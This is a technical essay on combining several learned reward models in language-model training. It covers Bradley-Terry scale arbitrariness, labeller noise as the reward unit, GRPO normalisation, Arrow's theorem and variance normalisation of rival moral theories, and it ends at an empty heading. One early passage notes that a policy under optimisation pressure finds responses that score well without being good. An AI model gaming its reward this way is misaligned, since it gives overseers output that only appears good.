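# Combining several learned reward models when their scales are arbitrary

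## How a model is trained on several rewards at once

A language model answers a prompt by choosing one word at a time, partly at random, so for any prompt it defines a probability distribution over possible responses. Researchers call this a policy. Developers first train the model to imitate large amounts of text, then adjust the policy to make good responses more likely, often using reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model writes responses, each response receives a numerical score, and the training algorithm shifts probability towards high-scoring responses.

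The reward often comes from a reward model, a separate network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single score. Many developers now add several rewards in one training run, for instance one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. Adding them sets how much extra helpfulness makes up for a given loss of harmlessness. The people whose judgments went into the two reward models usually weren't asked about this tradeoff.

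### From human choices to a policy

Hardly anyone could write down a formula for a helpful response, but most people can look at two responses and pick the more helpful one. Reward models usually start from such picks. In the standard procedure, which Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, set out in detail, an annotator sees a prompt $x$ with two responses and chooses one. Developers then assume the Bradley-Terry model, under which the chance of preferring response $y$ to response $y'$ depends only on the difference between their rewards:

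$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

Equal rewards mean a 50% chance of being chosen. A lead of one point raises that to 73%, two points to 88%, and five points to more than 99%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible under this formula. It does this by minimising the sum of $\log(1+e^{-d})$ over all recorded pairs, where $d$ is the winner's reward minus the loser's.

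*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes two learned reward models trained on different kinds of data. DeepSeek trained the helpfulness model on 66,000 pairs of responses, using an earlier DeepSeek model as the judge. It trained the safety model on 106,000 prompts with responses individually labelled "safe" or "unsafe". For mathematics and programming, it used only rules that check the answer, with no reward model.

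With a reward $r$ in hand, the developer looks for a policy $\pi$ that earns a high reward on average. Pushing this as far as it will go is a bad idea, because a reward model is an imperfect stand-in for human judgment, and a policy under enough pressure ends up with responses that score well without being good. (DeepSeek, worried about exactly this, confined its preference-based rewards to the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in its final training stage.) So the usual objective subtracts a penalty for moving away from the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the model as it stood before reinforcement learning:

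$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

KL stands for the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over responses from $\pi$. It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as $\pi$ favours responses that the reference policy rarely gives. The positive number $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty for moving away from the reference policy.

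This problem has an exact solution for each prompt:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

Here $Z(x)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Substituting $\pi^*$ into the objective for a given prompt gives $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. The first term does not depend on $\pi$, and the second is never positive and is zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the best policy. It is the reference policy with every response reweighted by an exponential of its reward.

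Because of the exponential, the scale of a reward strongly affects the policy. With $\beta = 1$, a lead of 2.3 points multiplies a response's odds against another response by about ten. Doubling all the rewards raises that factor to about a hundred, although the ranking of the responses stays the same. A developer using one reward can restore the original policy by doubling $\beta$ too, but when two rewards are combined, the single $\beta$ cannot correct the size of one relative to the other.

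### Group-relative training

Nobody can compute the ideal policy directly, because there are far too many possible responses, so training algorithms work from samples. A common one is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). An older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization, trains an additional network, typically about as large as the policy, to estimate what reward to expect. GRPO does without it. For each prompt it samples a group of $G$ responses, scores them, and compares each score with the rest of the group:

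$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

The result $A_i$ is the response's advantage. Training makes the response more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, and the size of the advantage determines how large the change is. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the advantage as the value of a response relative to other responses to the same prompt, so GRPO needs many samples per prompt. DeepSeek sampled 64 responses per question in its mathematics work and 16 for R1.

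If three responses have rewards 1, 2 and 3, their mean is 2 and their sample standard deviation is 1, so the advantages are −1, 0 and 1. Rewards of 10, 20 and 30 give the same advantages, as do 101, 102 and 103. With a single reward, GRPO therefore removes the reward's offset and scale. *DeepSeekMath* notes that this suits reward models, since they are trained on comparisons between responses to the same question.

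### Several rewards, one number

Developers use several rewards because they want a model to have several qualities. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a paper from NVIDIA, lists efficiency, safety, coherence and the avoidance of gender bias among the qualities that developers have recently trained for alongside accuracy. Limits on length and format are also common. Some of these goals conflict. For example, a model that has to keep its answers short has less room to reason its way to the correct one.

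The other source of multiple rewards is disagreement among annotators. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) points out that fitting a single reward model to all their choices already merges their preferences, in a way that is hard to inspect. A developer can keep the disagreement visible by training one reward model for each group of people. The developer still has to combine the models, but that step is then easier to inspect.

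The usual way to combine $n$ rewards is a weighted sum:

$$R(x,y) = w_1 r_1(x,y) + w_2 r_2(x,y) + \cdots + w_n r_n(x,y)$$

The developer picks the positive weights $w_1, \ldots, w_n$, and one point of the first reward is then worth $w_1/w_2$ points of the second. *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (November 2026) still starts from this arrangement, in which each response receives a list of rewards, the user supplies the weights, and GRPO combines the rewards into one number and normalises it within the group.

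Often the weights all equal one. In the last training stage of *DeepSeek-R1*, the total was the sum of a reasoning reward, a general reward and a language reward. DeepSeek gave each general query either a helpfulness reward or a safety reward, so it never had to add the two for the same response. The language reward is the share of words in the intended language, so it lies between 0 and 1, but DeepSeek added it to learned scores that have their own scale.

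Rewards with equal weights can still have unequal influence if their ranges differ. Liu and colleagues train a model to call software tools using a format reward that is either 0 or 1 and a correctness reward that runs from −3 to 3. In a plain sum, going from worst to best on correctness counts six times as much as doing so on format. A developer may well want this, since a correctly formatted call to the wrong tool is useless, but the ratio comes from how someone happened to write the two scoring rules.

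GRPO's normalisation does not help with this, because it comes after the rewards are added. If the three responses above have helpfulness rewards of 1, 2 and 3, and harmlessness rewards of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the sums are 1.3, 2.2 and 3.1, the advantages are −1, 0 and 1, and training favours the most helpful response. If the harmlessness rewards are multiplied by 100, they still rank the responses in the same order, but the sums become 31, 22 and 13, the advantages become 1, 0 and −1, and training favours the least helpful response. *MO-GRPO* (2025) observes more generally that the reward that varies most within the group can dominate the advantage.

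Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, think there is "no obvious principle" for choosing how to combine rewards, because the goal is not precisely defined. If they are right, a developer can't just look up the correct multiplier.

### What it takes to compare two scales

Economists and philosophers had this problem with measures of people's welfare long before language models existed. Their field, social choice theory, studies how to combine many individual judgments into one collective judgment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* explains that the field classifies numbers by how much one can change them without losing real information.

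Ordinal information consists only of order, like the finishing places in a race. The places show who finished ahead of whom, but not whether the gap was a second or an hour. Changing the labels loses no information as long as the order stays the same.

Cardinal information also includes the relative size of differences. Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, for example, means multiplying by 1.8 and adding 32. The step from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is as large as the step from 20 to 30, and this remains true in Fahrenheit, where the readings are 50, 68 and 86. The ratio of two readings does change, since 20 is twice 10 but 68 is not twice 50, so that ratio depends on the scale and is not a fact about heat. A conversion of the form $r \mapsto a r + b$, with $a$ greater than zero, is a positive affine transformation. The constant $b$ shifts the scale and the factor $a$ stretches or shrinks it.

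All this concerns one scale at a time. Comparing two scales takes more, and there are two separate things one might want to compare.

Unit comparability means that differences on one scale can be compared in size with differences on another. For example, if thermometers in a kitchen and a bedroom both measure in degrees Celsius, but each is off by its own unknown constant, we can tell whether the kitchen warmed up twice as much as the bedroom, but not which room is warmer. Formally, each scale may have its own shift $b_i$, but all must share the same factor $a$.

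Level comparability means that positions on different scales can be ranked against each other. For example, two identical strips, one in the kitchen and one in the bedroom, turn from blue to green to red as they warm up. If the kitchen strip is red and the bedroom strip is green, the kitchen is warmer, but the strips don't show by how much. One may stretch or squeeze the scales in any way that preserves order, provided that both are changed in the same way.

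A weighted sum requires the rewards to have comparable units but not comparable levels. Replacing every reward $r_i$ with $a r_i + b_i$, with the same positive $a$ throughout, multiplies the total by $a$ and adds a constant, so the responses stay in the same order. If each reward has its own factor, the order can reverse, as it did when the harmlessness reward was multiplied by 100. Choosing the weights carefully does not solve this problem, because a weight of 2 on harmlessness has no definite meaning until someone defines one point of harmlessness.

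### Arrow's theorem, with criteria as voters

Keeping only each reward model's rankings and discarding its scores would avoid the problem of arbitrary scales, but a theorem published by the economist Kenneth Arrow in 1951 limits what this can achieve. Arrow was writing about voters, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) explains that criteria can take their place.

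Arrow proved that when there are three or more alternatives, no rule for combining several criteria's rankings into an overall ranking can meet all of the following conditions. The rule must work for any combination of rankings and produce an overall ranking without cycles. If every criterion ranks A above B, the overall ranking must too. The overall order of A and B must depend only on how each criterion orders those two, not on where any third alternative ranks. No single criterion may always determine the overall ranking.

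Majority voting among criteria can fail by ranking models in a cycle. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from published test results for three older language models on formal logic questions. From best to worst, the order was GPT-4, Qwen1.5, GPT-3.5 on accuracy; Qwen1.5, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 on speed; and GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Qwen1.5 on brevity. So GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on two of the three criteria, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on two, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on two. A search through sets of three criteria found such cycles in 51 of the test's 57 subjects. Averaging the ranks removes the cycles but violates the requirement that a third option not affect the order of two others. On one subject, adding a model less accurate than all the others reversed the order of two models already on the list.

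A reasonable objection to applying the theorem here is that voters might rank the options in any order, whereas criteria are more predictable. Gordienko and colleagues argue that real metrics follow patterns regular enough to rule out many of the troublesome combinations. In 1,426 of the 3,486 settings they examined, the rankings had a structure that guarantees majority voting a consistent result on every subject. Reward models look like a harder case because the same rule has to work for many different prompts, each with its own set of responses, and nobody can say beforehand how helpfulness and harmlessness will rank them.

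The theorem also assumes that only rankings are available. Arrow made this assumption deliberately, writing that adding one person's utility to another's "seems to make no sense". Reward models do return numbers, but the economist Amartya Sen later showed that the impossibility holds even with cardinal scores if the scores of different voters, or different criteria, are not comparable with one another. Adding the scores of different reward models therefore requires a reason to treat them as comparable.

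## What preference comparisons reveal about the size of a reward

A reward model gets its numbers from labellers' choices, so any reason to compare two reward scales would have to come from those choices too. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the predicted choices depend on the size of the gap between two rewards, as well as on which is larger, but they don't fix the scale. A developer can add a constant to every reward for a prompt, or enlarge all the gaps by the same factor and assume noisier labellers, without changing the predictions. The constant doesn't affect how a weighted sum of rewards ranks responses to that prompt, but enlarging the gaps can, because it gives that reward model more influence on the sum.

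### The zero point is arbitrary

Let $C(x)$ be any function of the prompt, and add it to the reward of every response to that prompt. The gap between two responses is then

$$\big[r(x,y) + C(x)\big] - \big[r(x,y') + C(x)\big] = r(x,y) - r(x,y')$$

Annotators compare two responses to the same prompt, so $C(x)$ cancels and every Bradley-Terry probability stays the same, even if $C$ is 5 for a question about cooking and −40 for a question about tax. This is why the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that a reward model is "not an absolute measurement device". A cooking answer that scores 4 for helpfulness isn't necessarily more helpful than a tax answer that scores 2. It is also meaningless to call a helpfulness score of 4 higher than a harmlessness score of 2, so the labels provide no level comparability.

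A weighted sum of rewards doesn't need a zero point. Adding a term $C(x)$ that depends only on the prompt to one reward shifts the total equally for every response to that prompt, so neither the ideal policy nor GRPO's advantages change. But Wang and colleagues point out that any non-linear transformation of a reward gives different results for different choices of $C(x)$, so a developer who wants to use one has to pick a zero point first.

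### The unit is the labellers' noise

Let $u(x,y)$ be how good a response really is on one criterion, in some unit that would let us compare criteria. A labeller perceives this quality with a random error and picks whichever response seems better. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, give the kind of error that leads to the Bradley-Terry model, namely independent draws from a bell-shaped but lopsided curve called the Gumbel distribution. If the errors have size $s$, the chance of choosing $y$ over $y'$ is

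$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{u(x,y) - u(x,y')}{s}\right)$$

Multiplying every quality and $s$ by ten doesn't change the fraction, so we can infer the size of a gap from the choices only relative to the labellers' errors. The reward model learns $r = \lambda u$ plus the arbitrary constant, where $\lambda = 1/s$ is the labellers' consistency.

The Bradley-Terry model avoids this problem by setting $s$ to 1. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) lists this as one of the assumptions needed to derive the model. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) leaves the noise level out of its formula because rescaling the reward has the same effect as changing the noise. That is sensible when fitting one reward model. When Fang and colleagues tried to learn the noise level along with the reward, they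 found that multiplying both by the same positive number left the predictions unchanged. So one point of a Bradley-Terry reward equals one unit of noise in the judgements of whichever labellers made the comparisons.

Suppose one pool of labellers judges helpfulness and another judges harmlessness, and each pool sees two responses that differ by the same true amount. The helpfulness pool picks the better response 73% of the time. The harmlessness pool, which has clearer instructions and more time, picks it 88% of the time. The helpfulness model learns a gap of about 1 and the harmlessness model a gap of about 2. Adding the two rewards then counts harmlessness twice as heavily, because its labellers made fewer mistakes.

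People's consistency can vary a lot. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 judgments about which of two rotated bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters had set the angles, so Xing knew the true gap in every trial and could calculate a slope for how strongly each person's choices responded to it. The slopes ranged from 0.45 to 2.70. For the same bars, a reward model fitted to the most consistent person would have had reward gaps six times as large as one fitted to the least consistent person. The result may not carry over to judgments of chatbot answers, and pools of labellers probably differ less than individuals do.

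Xing's main worry is that consistency also depends on what people are comparing. When labellers split evenly, the two responses may be equally good, or one may contain a serious error that few of them noticed. A Bradley-Terry model treats both cases as a small gap, and it can even rank responses in the wrong order as a result. In one of Xing's examples, three responses have true values of 2, 1 and 0, and labellers find the difference between the middle and worst responses much easier to see than the other differences. They prefer the best response to each of the others by 52.5% to 47.5%, and the middle response to the worst by 62% to 38%. The majority is right in every comparison, but the fitted rewards are about 0.27 for the best response, 0.33 for the middle one and 0 for the worst, so the model ranks the middle response first.

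Real votes show only a small sign of this. Xing examined 15,001 votes comparing 32 language models on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers, and found that giving each model a single score could not account for the results. The misfit was only 0.0034 bits per comparison, and pooling different voters and prompts could also have caused it. Using a single consistency factor for each reward is therefore a simplification, but perhaps a reasonable one.

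### What other kinds of choices would settle

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) shows how much of a reward function cannot be determined even with unlimited data. In its setting, an agent takes a series of steps, each with its own reward, and people compare whole sequences by their total reward.

If comparisons follow the Bradley-Terry model and the noise level is known, they determine total rewards up to one additive constant. If people can also compare fragments of any length, including an empty one, the comparisons determine that constant too, and only the rewards for impossible steps remain unknown. In language model training, nobody compares responses to different prompts, so each prompt has its own unknown constant.

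Noiseless comparisons reveal less about the size of a reward than noisy ones. If people always choose the sequence with the higher total, they make the same choice whether the gap is small or large. Multiplying the reward by any positive number therefore changes none of their choices, and in some environments many other order-preserving distortions don't either. Fallible labellers in this model make more mistakes when the options are close, so a 27% error rate indicates a smaller gap than a 12% error rate.

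Choices between lotteries are a third source of information. Suppose a person can have the middle of three responses for certain or a coin flip between the best and the worst. If they are indifferent, they value the middle response exactly halfway between the other two. Enough of these choices determine the relative sizes of all the gaps, but Skalse and colleagues show that they determine the total rewards only up to a positive affine transformation. Each reward therefore has a cardinal scale with its own arbitrary shift and positive factor, and the exchange rate between two rewards is still undetermined.

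Only noisy comparisons seem to fix the unit, and only if the noise level is known. Nobody knows it for a real pool of labellers, so the data determine $\lambda u$ but not $u$. Skalse and colleagues stress that their result depends heavily on the exact form of the noise. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) study the related problem of inferring rewards from people's behaviour. They think an error-free model of that behaviour will never be realistic.

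### Why one reward is safe and a sum isn't

Skalse and colleagues also treat ambiguity as harmless if every reward function that fits the data leads to the same result. Ambiguity in the scale of a single reward meets this condition, because either GRPO's normalisation or a change in $\beta$ cancels the scale.

A sum of two rewards fails. Write $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ for the consistency of the two pools. Apart from the constants, the total is

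$$R = w_1 \lambda_1 u_1 + w_2 \lambda_2 u_2$$

One unit of real quality on the first criterion therefore counts as much as $w_1\lambda_1 / (w_2\lambda_2)$ units on the second. This ratio depends on the labellers' error rates, through $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$, as well as on the weights the developer chose.

Market researchers ran into the same difficulty with surveys, where they use almost the same formula to estimate how much customers care about price or quality. *How Indecisiveness in Choice Behaviour affects the Magnitude of Parameter Estimates* explains that a larger estimate for one group of customers may mean only that its members answered more decisively. This causes no trouble within one group, but someone who compares two groups may wrongly conclude that one is more sensitive to price.

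### Could noise serve as a common currency?

One could argue that the labellers' noise is a good unit. In every Bradley-Terry reward model, a one-point lead means that labellers prefer the higher-scoring response 73% of the time. If nobody has measured how much helpfulness a gain in harmlessness is worth, counting steps that people can notice is at least not arbitrary.

The economist Francis Edgeworth made a proposal like this about people's welfare in 1881, writing that "Just perceivable increments of pleasure, of all pleasures for all persons, are equateable." Argenziano and Gilboa (2018) defend it in *Perception-Theoretic Foundations of Weighted Utilitarianism*. A just noticeable difference is the smallest change that someone can reliably detect, which psychologists usually take to mean detecting it 75% of the time. Argenziano and Gilboa assume that if a change affects only one person,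 society should prefer it exactly when that person notices an improvement. From this they derive that society should divide each person's utility by the size of their just noticeable difference, then add up the results.

They think this matches common moral intuitions. A disabled driver notices every extra hundred metres from the car park and a healthy driver may not, so the disabled driver should get the nearer space. The method needs only people's choices, and it compares differences in happiness, never absolute levels.

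The idea of adding up people's just noticeable differences carries over almost exactly to reward models, with criteria in place of people. In every Bradley-Terry reward, a 75% chance of being chosen corresponds to a lead of $\log 3$, or about 1.1 points, so adding the rewards with equal weights adds up just noticeable differences.

But Argenziano and Gilboa also describe a case where the method gives a result that most people find unfair. A connoisseur and another person are to share two bottles of wine, one excellent and one ordinary. The connoisseur notices many steps of quality between the bottles and the other person notices few, so the method gives the connoisseur the excellent one. Argenziano and Gilboa suggest that this seems unfair because the other person could learn to appreciate good wine, and that a model covering several periods would take the learning into account.

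That defence doesn't help with reward models. Better-trained harmlessness labellers would notice finer differences, which would raise the weight of harmlessness in the sum, but harm doesn't become more important when people get better at spotting it. The disabled driver's sensitivity matters because the driver is the one who has to walk. Labellers judge responses on behalf of other people, so their error rate reflects how well they judge rather than how much the difference matters to those people.

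Their choices also mix error with disagreement. If everyone in a pool cares deeply about a moral question but they split 60 to 40, the fitted gap is 0.4. If 99% of another pool mildly prefer the answer without a spelling mistake, the gap is 4.6, more than ten times as large. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and finds 0.27 for MultiPref, a set of 10,000 comparisons, and 0.39 for HelpSteer2, a set of 12,000. The labels were collected in different ways, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but both are far from perfect agreement. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) suggests giving less weight to annotators who contradict themselves, which would presumably widen the fitted gaps and so change the exchange rate too.

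Small gains in probability also add surprisingly large rewards near certainty. Raising a response's chance of being chosen over some reference response from 99% to 99.9% adds 2.3 points, slightly more than raising it from 50% to 90%. Wang and colleagues compare a response with a 90% chance of beating the reference on each of two properties with one that has a 45% chance on the first and a 99% chance on the second. Their summed raw rewards are equal, although the second response is more likely than not to lose on the first property.

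Even within one criterion, labels can show which answer won without showing how much the win matters. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) gives the example of a critical medical prompt, where avoiding a false answer matters more than winning on some other prompt. Edgeworth's unit is at least definite, unlike most alternatives. But a developer who adds raw rewards on this basis weights each criterion by how easily labellers agree about it, which I doubt any developer would choose as a goal.

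### Training choices move the scale too

So far we have assumed that the reward model accurately reproduces the labellers' choice probabilities. In practice, most pairs get only a few labels, so the size of the gaps between rewards also depends on how the developer trains the model.

Suppose each pair has one label and the reward model already ranks every pair correctly. Doubling all the rewards always lowers the loss. The loss on a pair with gap $d$ is $\log(1+e^{-d})$, which is 0.127 for a gap of 2 and 0.018 for a gap of 4. No finite gap minimizes this loss, so the gaps keep growing until training stops. Contradictory labels normally prevent this, since a large gap produces a large loss on any label that disagrees with it. *ResponseRank* (2025) notes that a unique solution, up to a constant, requires the comparisons to link the items in both directions. A prompt with one pair and one label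 doesn't meet that condition.

A large network can also memorise individual pairs, including contradictory ones. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) found that the training loss dropped sharply after each pass through the data, a sign of memorisation, while accuracy on new pairs was best after one pass. Longer training doesn't always widen the gap between the scores of preferred and rejected responses, though. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) describes "reward inflation", in which both scores rose but the difference hardly changed. This is drift in the arbitrary constant, and it doesn't affect how a weighted sum ranks the responses to a prompt if it is the same for all of them.

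Penalizing large rewards would stabilize the scale, but most reward models have no such penalty, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) tested an indirect penalty on reward models that learn from graded judgments, which use thresholds on the reward gap to separate one grade from the next. Without a penalty, the rewards and thresholds grew together without limit. Penalizing large thresholds also kept the rewards bounded, because the loss ties the two together, and a stronger penalty produced somewhat smaller rewards. A developer who tunes this penalty to make training stable therefore also changes how much the model's reward counts when it is combined with others.

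Some developers build a scale into the loss. For Llama 2, Meta subtracted a margin from the preferred response's lead in reward. The margin was larger when annotators had rated the two responses further apart, so a clear winner needed a larger lead to reach the same loss. The scale also depends on how the responses are sampled. *Reward Learning from Best-of-$N$ Preference Data* (2026) shows that when the preferred response is the best of $N$ samples, raising $N$ widens every reward gap, and sampling from a different model can widen some gaps more than others.

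### Three responses and one multiplier

Suppose a user asks how to get rid of a wasps' nest. Response A gives full instructions, including a dangerous method. Response B describes only the safer methods, and response C mostly recommends calling a professional. Two reward models score them as follows.

| Response | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 0 |
| B | 3 | 2 |
| C | 1 | 3 |

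If we multiply harmlessness by $k$ before adding the scores, the totals are $6$ for A, $3 + 2k$ for B and $1 + 3k$ for C. A wins when $k$ is below 1.5, B wins between 1.5 and 2, and C wins above 2, even though the order on each criterion stays the same.

The trained policy gives each response a probability rather than always picking the one with the highest total. If the reference policy is equally likely to produce each of the three responses and $\beta = 1$, these probabilities are proportional to the exponentials of the totals.

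| $k$ | Totals for A, B, C | Chance of A | Chance of B | Chance of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6, 5, 4 | 67% | 24% | 9% |
| 1.75 | 6, 6.5, 6.25 | 25% | 42% | 33% |
| 3 | 6, 9, 10 | 1% | 27% | 72% |

Adding 100 to all the harmlessness scores would change none of these percentages. Tripling the scores changes A from the most common answer to a rare one. B, the compromise, gets at most 43% whatever $k$ is.

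A change in $k$ could come from a change in how consistently labellers judge harmlessness. At $k = 1$, C leads B by one point on harmlessness, which means that labellers judge C safer 73% of the time. At $k = 3$, the lead is three points, and they judge C safer 95% of the time. With a weighted sum, a developer who replaced careless harmlessness labellers with careful ones could therefore turn a model that usually describes the dangerous method into one that usually recommends a professional. Setting the weight on harmlessness to one third would cancel the change, but the developer would know to do this only if they knew that the labellers' consistency had tripled.

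## Equal variance as an equal say for rival moral theories

Philosophers have an unknown multiplier of their own, which appears when they ask how to act while unsure which moral theory is true. One popular answer copies the way people handle ordinary uncertainty. Each theory gives every option a number for its choiceworthiness, meaning how strong the reasons for choosing it are. You multiply each number by your credence in the theory (how probable you think it is), add up, and pick the option with the highest total:

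$$\mathrm{EC}(A) = p_1 v_1(A) + p_2 v_2(A) + \cdots + p_n v_n(A)$$

Here $p_i$ is the credence in theory $i$ and $v_i(A)$ is the choiceworthiness of option $A$ on that theory. A weighted sum needs unit comparability, but moral theories don't come with a shared unit.

MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2020), in *Statistical Normalization Methods in Interpersonal and Intertheoretic Comparisons*, give the example of halving average wellbeing to quadruple the population. This is an improvement under total utilitarianism, because the sum of everyone's wellbeing doubles, but a change for the worse under average utilitarianism. Neither theory provides a way to compare the size of the gain under one with the size of the loss under the other.

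Simple guesses about how to put total and average utilitarianism on a common scale let one theory dominate. If we assume that they agree about the stakes in a world with one person, then in a world of billions the stakes are huge on total utilitarianism and tiny on average utilitarianism. The total view then settles almost every question about population, even for someone who thinks it is probably false. If we assume instead that the theories agree about the stakes in worlds with $10^{100}$ people, the average view settles almost everything. Some philosophers conclude that most moral theories can't be compared.

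### Four ways to fix the scale

In 2000 the philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed the Principle of Equity among Moral Theories. In any decision, it treats each theory's best available option as equally good and each theory's worst as equally bad. Lockhart defended this as "fair competition among moral theories", like an election in which every ballot counts the same however strongly the voter feels.

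The obvious complaint is that other rules look just as fair. Amartya Sen had already made it in 1970 about a similar rule for people's utilities, and the philosopher Andrew Sepielli later made it against Lockhart. Each mentioned an alternative to show how arbitrary the choice was, without endorsing it. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord add equal variance, which they do endorse. Under each rule, we divide a theory's values by some measure of their spread:

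| Rule | Divide the theory's values by |
|---|---|
| Equal range (Lockhart) | $\max v - \min v$ |
| Equal distance from maximum to mean (Sepielli) | $\max v - \mu$ |
| Equal distance from mean to minimum (Sen) | $\mu - \min v$ |
| Equal variance | $\sigma = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{n}\sum_A (v(A)-\mu)^2}$ |

Here $\mu$ is the theory's mean value over the $n$ options and $\sigma$ is its standard deviation, the square root of the variance. Subtracting the mean as well as dividing by $\sigma$ turns the values into z-scores without changing any decision. Developers also rescale rewards this way in model training. If a theory values all options equally, $\sigma$ is zero and we can't divide by it, but we can leave that theory's values unscaled because they don't affect the choice.

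The rules can disagree even in a small case. Suppose someone gives equal credence to a duty theory, which only sorts acts into permitted (1) and forbidden (0), and a welfare theory, which grades them from 0 to 6. There are six options, and C, D and E have the same values.

| Option | Duty | Welfare | Total, equal range | Total, equal variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 6 | 1.00 | 3.0 |
| B | 0 | 3 | 0.50 | 1.5 |
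| C, D, E (each) | 1 | 1 | 1.17 | 2.5 |
| F | 0 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.0 |

The duty values have a range of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and the welfare values have a range of 6 and a standard deviation of 2. So one duty point is worth six welfare points under equal range, but only four under equal variance. A scores five welfare points more than C and one duty point less. C (or D or E) therefore wins under equal range, and A wins under equal variance.

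### What an equal say means

MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord judge the rules by their "principle of equal say", which holds that two theories should have equal influence over your decisions if you have equal credence in them. They admit that this is vague, but it's enough to rule out some of the rules.

Suppose that on one moral theory, nine options are worth 10 and the tenth is a disaster worth 0, while on a second theory, nine options are worth 0 and the tenth is worth 10. It's hard to see why either theory should count for more. But the distance from maximum to mean is 1 on the first theory and 9 on the second, so Sepielli's rule makes every difference on the first theory count nine times as much. Sen's rule has the same fault in reverse, favoring the second theory. Equal range and equal variance both treat the two theories alike.

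Their case against equal range concerns Sophie, who has 1% credence in an absolutist theory that forbids lying. Her other 99% is in a version of utilitarianism whose values run from ten billion lives of agony at worst to ten billion happy lives at best. Sophie can save her family from a murderer at the door by lying. If we equalise the theories' ranges over everything she might ever do, the step from honesty to lying covers the whole absolutist scale, so it counts as much as the step from ten billion happy lives to ten billion lives of agony. Saving a family of four covers roughly 0.00000002% of that distance. Under equal range, Sophie should therefore tell the truth, even if her credence in absolutism were only 0.000001%.

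Equal range is flawed because it uses only each theory's best and worst options. Utilitarianism gives most options similar values, far from the extremes, while absolutism puts nearly every option at one extreme or the other. Equal variance uses all the options, so it shrinks the absolutist scale relative to the utilitarian one. That seems right, but it proves only that equal range is worse than some alternatives.

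### The argument from distance

The main argument for variance relies on measuring a theory's say by its distance from uniformity. We can treat a theory's scores for $n$ options as a point in $n$-dimensional space. A uniform theory gives every option the same score $c$, so it never affects a decision and has no say. The farther a theory is from uniform, the more it can affect the total. Doubling the gaps between a theory's scores doubles both its distance from uniformity and its influence on the choice.

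So we measure a theory's say by its distance to the nearest uniform theory:

$$\min_c \sqrt{\sum_A (v(A)-c)^2}$$

The sum of squares is smallest when $c$ is the mean $\mu$. The distance is therefore $\sqrt{\sum_A (v(A)-\mu)^2}$, which equals $\sqrt{n}\,\sigma$. Since $n$ is the same for every theory, equal distances mean equal standard deviations, and so equal variances. In the example above, the distances before rescaling are 4.9 for welfare and 1.2 for duty, a ratio of four to one.

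This assumes ordinary straight-line distance, which MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord concede is "not obviously correct". If we add up the absolute differences instead of squaring them, the nearest uniform theory sits at the median, and we equalise the average distance from the median. If we count only the largest difference, the nearest uniform theory lies halfway between the best and worst options, and we are back to equalising the range. They prefer straight-line distance partly as a matter of mathematical taste, since it is the only distance in this family that treats all directions in the space alike.

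They also give an argument from voting power, which assumes that you don't yet know how your credence will be spread over the theories. Adding a small credence $p$ to one theory $v$ changes the choice between A and B only if the other theories left the two almost tied, within about $p$ times the gap $|v(A)-v(B)|$. The chance of this is proportional to the gap, and when it happens, the improvement according to $v$ equals the gap. The expected improvement is therefore proportional to $(v(A)-v(B))^2$, and the average of this square over all pairs of options is twice the variance.

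Here too, a different assumption leads to a different rule. If only the chance of changing the decision matters, and not how much better the new decision is, we should equalise the average absolute difference between options. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord think it more natural to count the size of the improvement. Equalising variance is the only rule that both arguments lead to, and they tentatively conclude that it is the best of the statistical methods. Readers who don't find their assumption more natural have much less reason to agree.

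### Which options count

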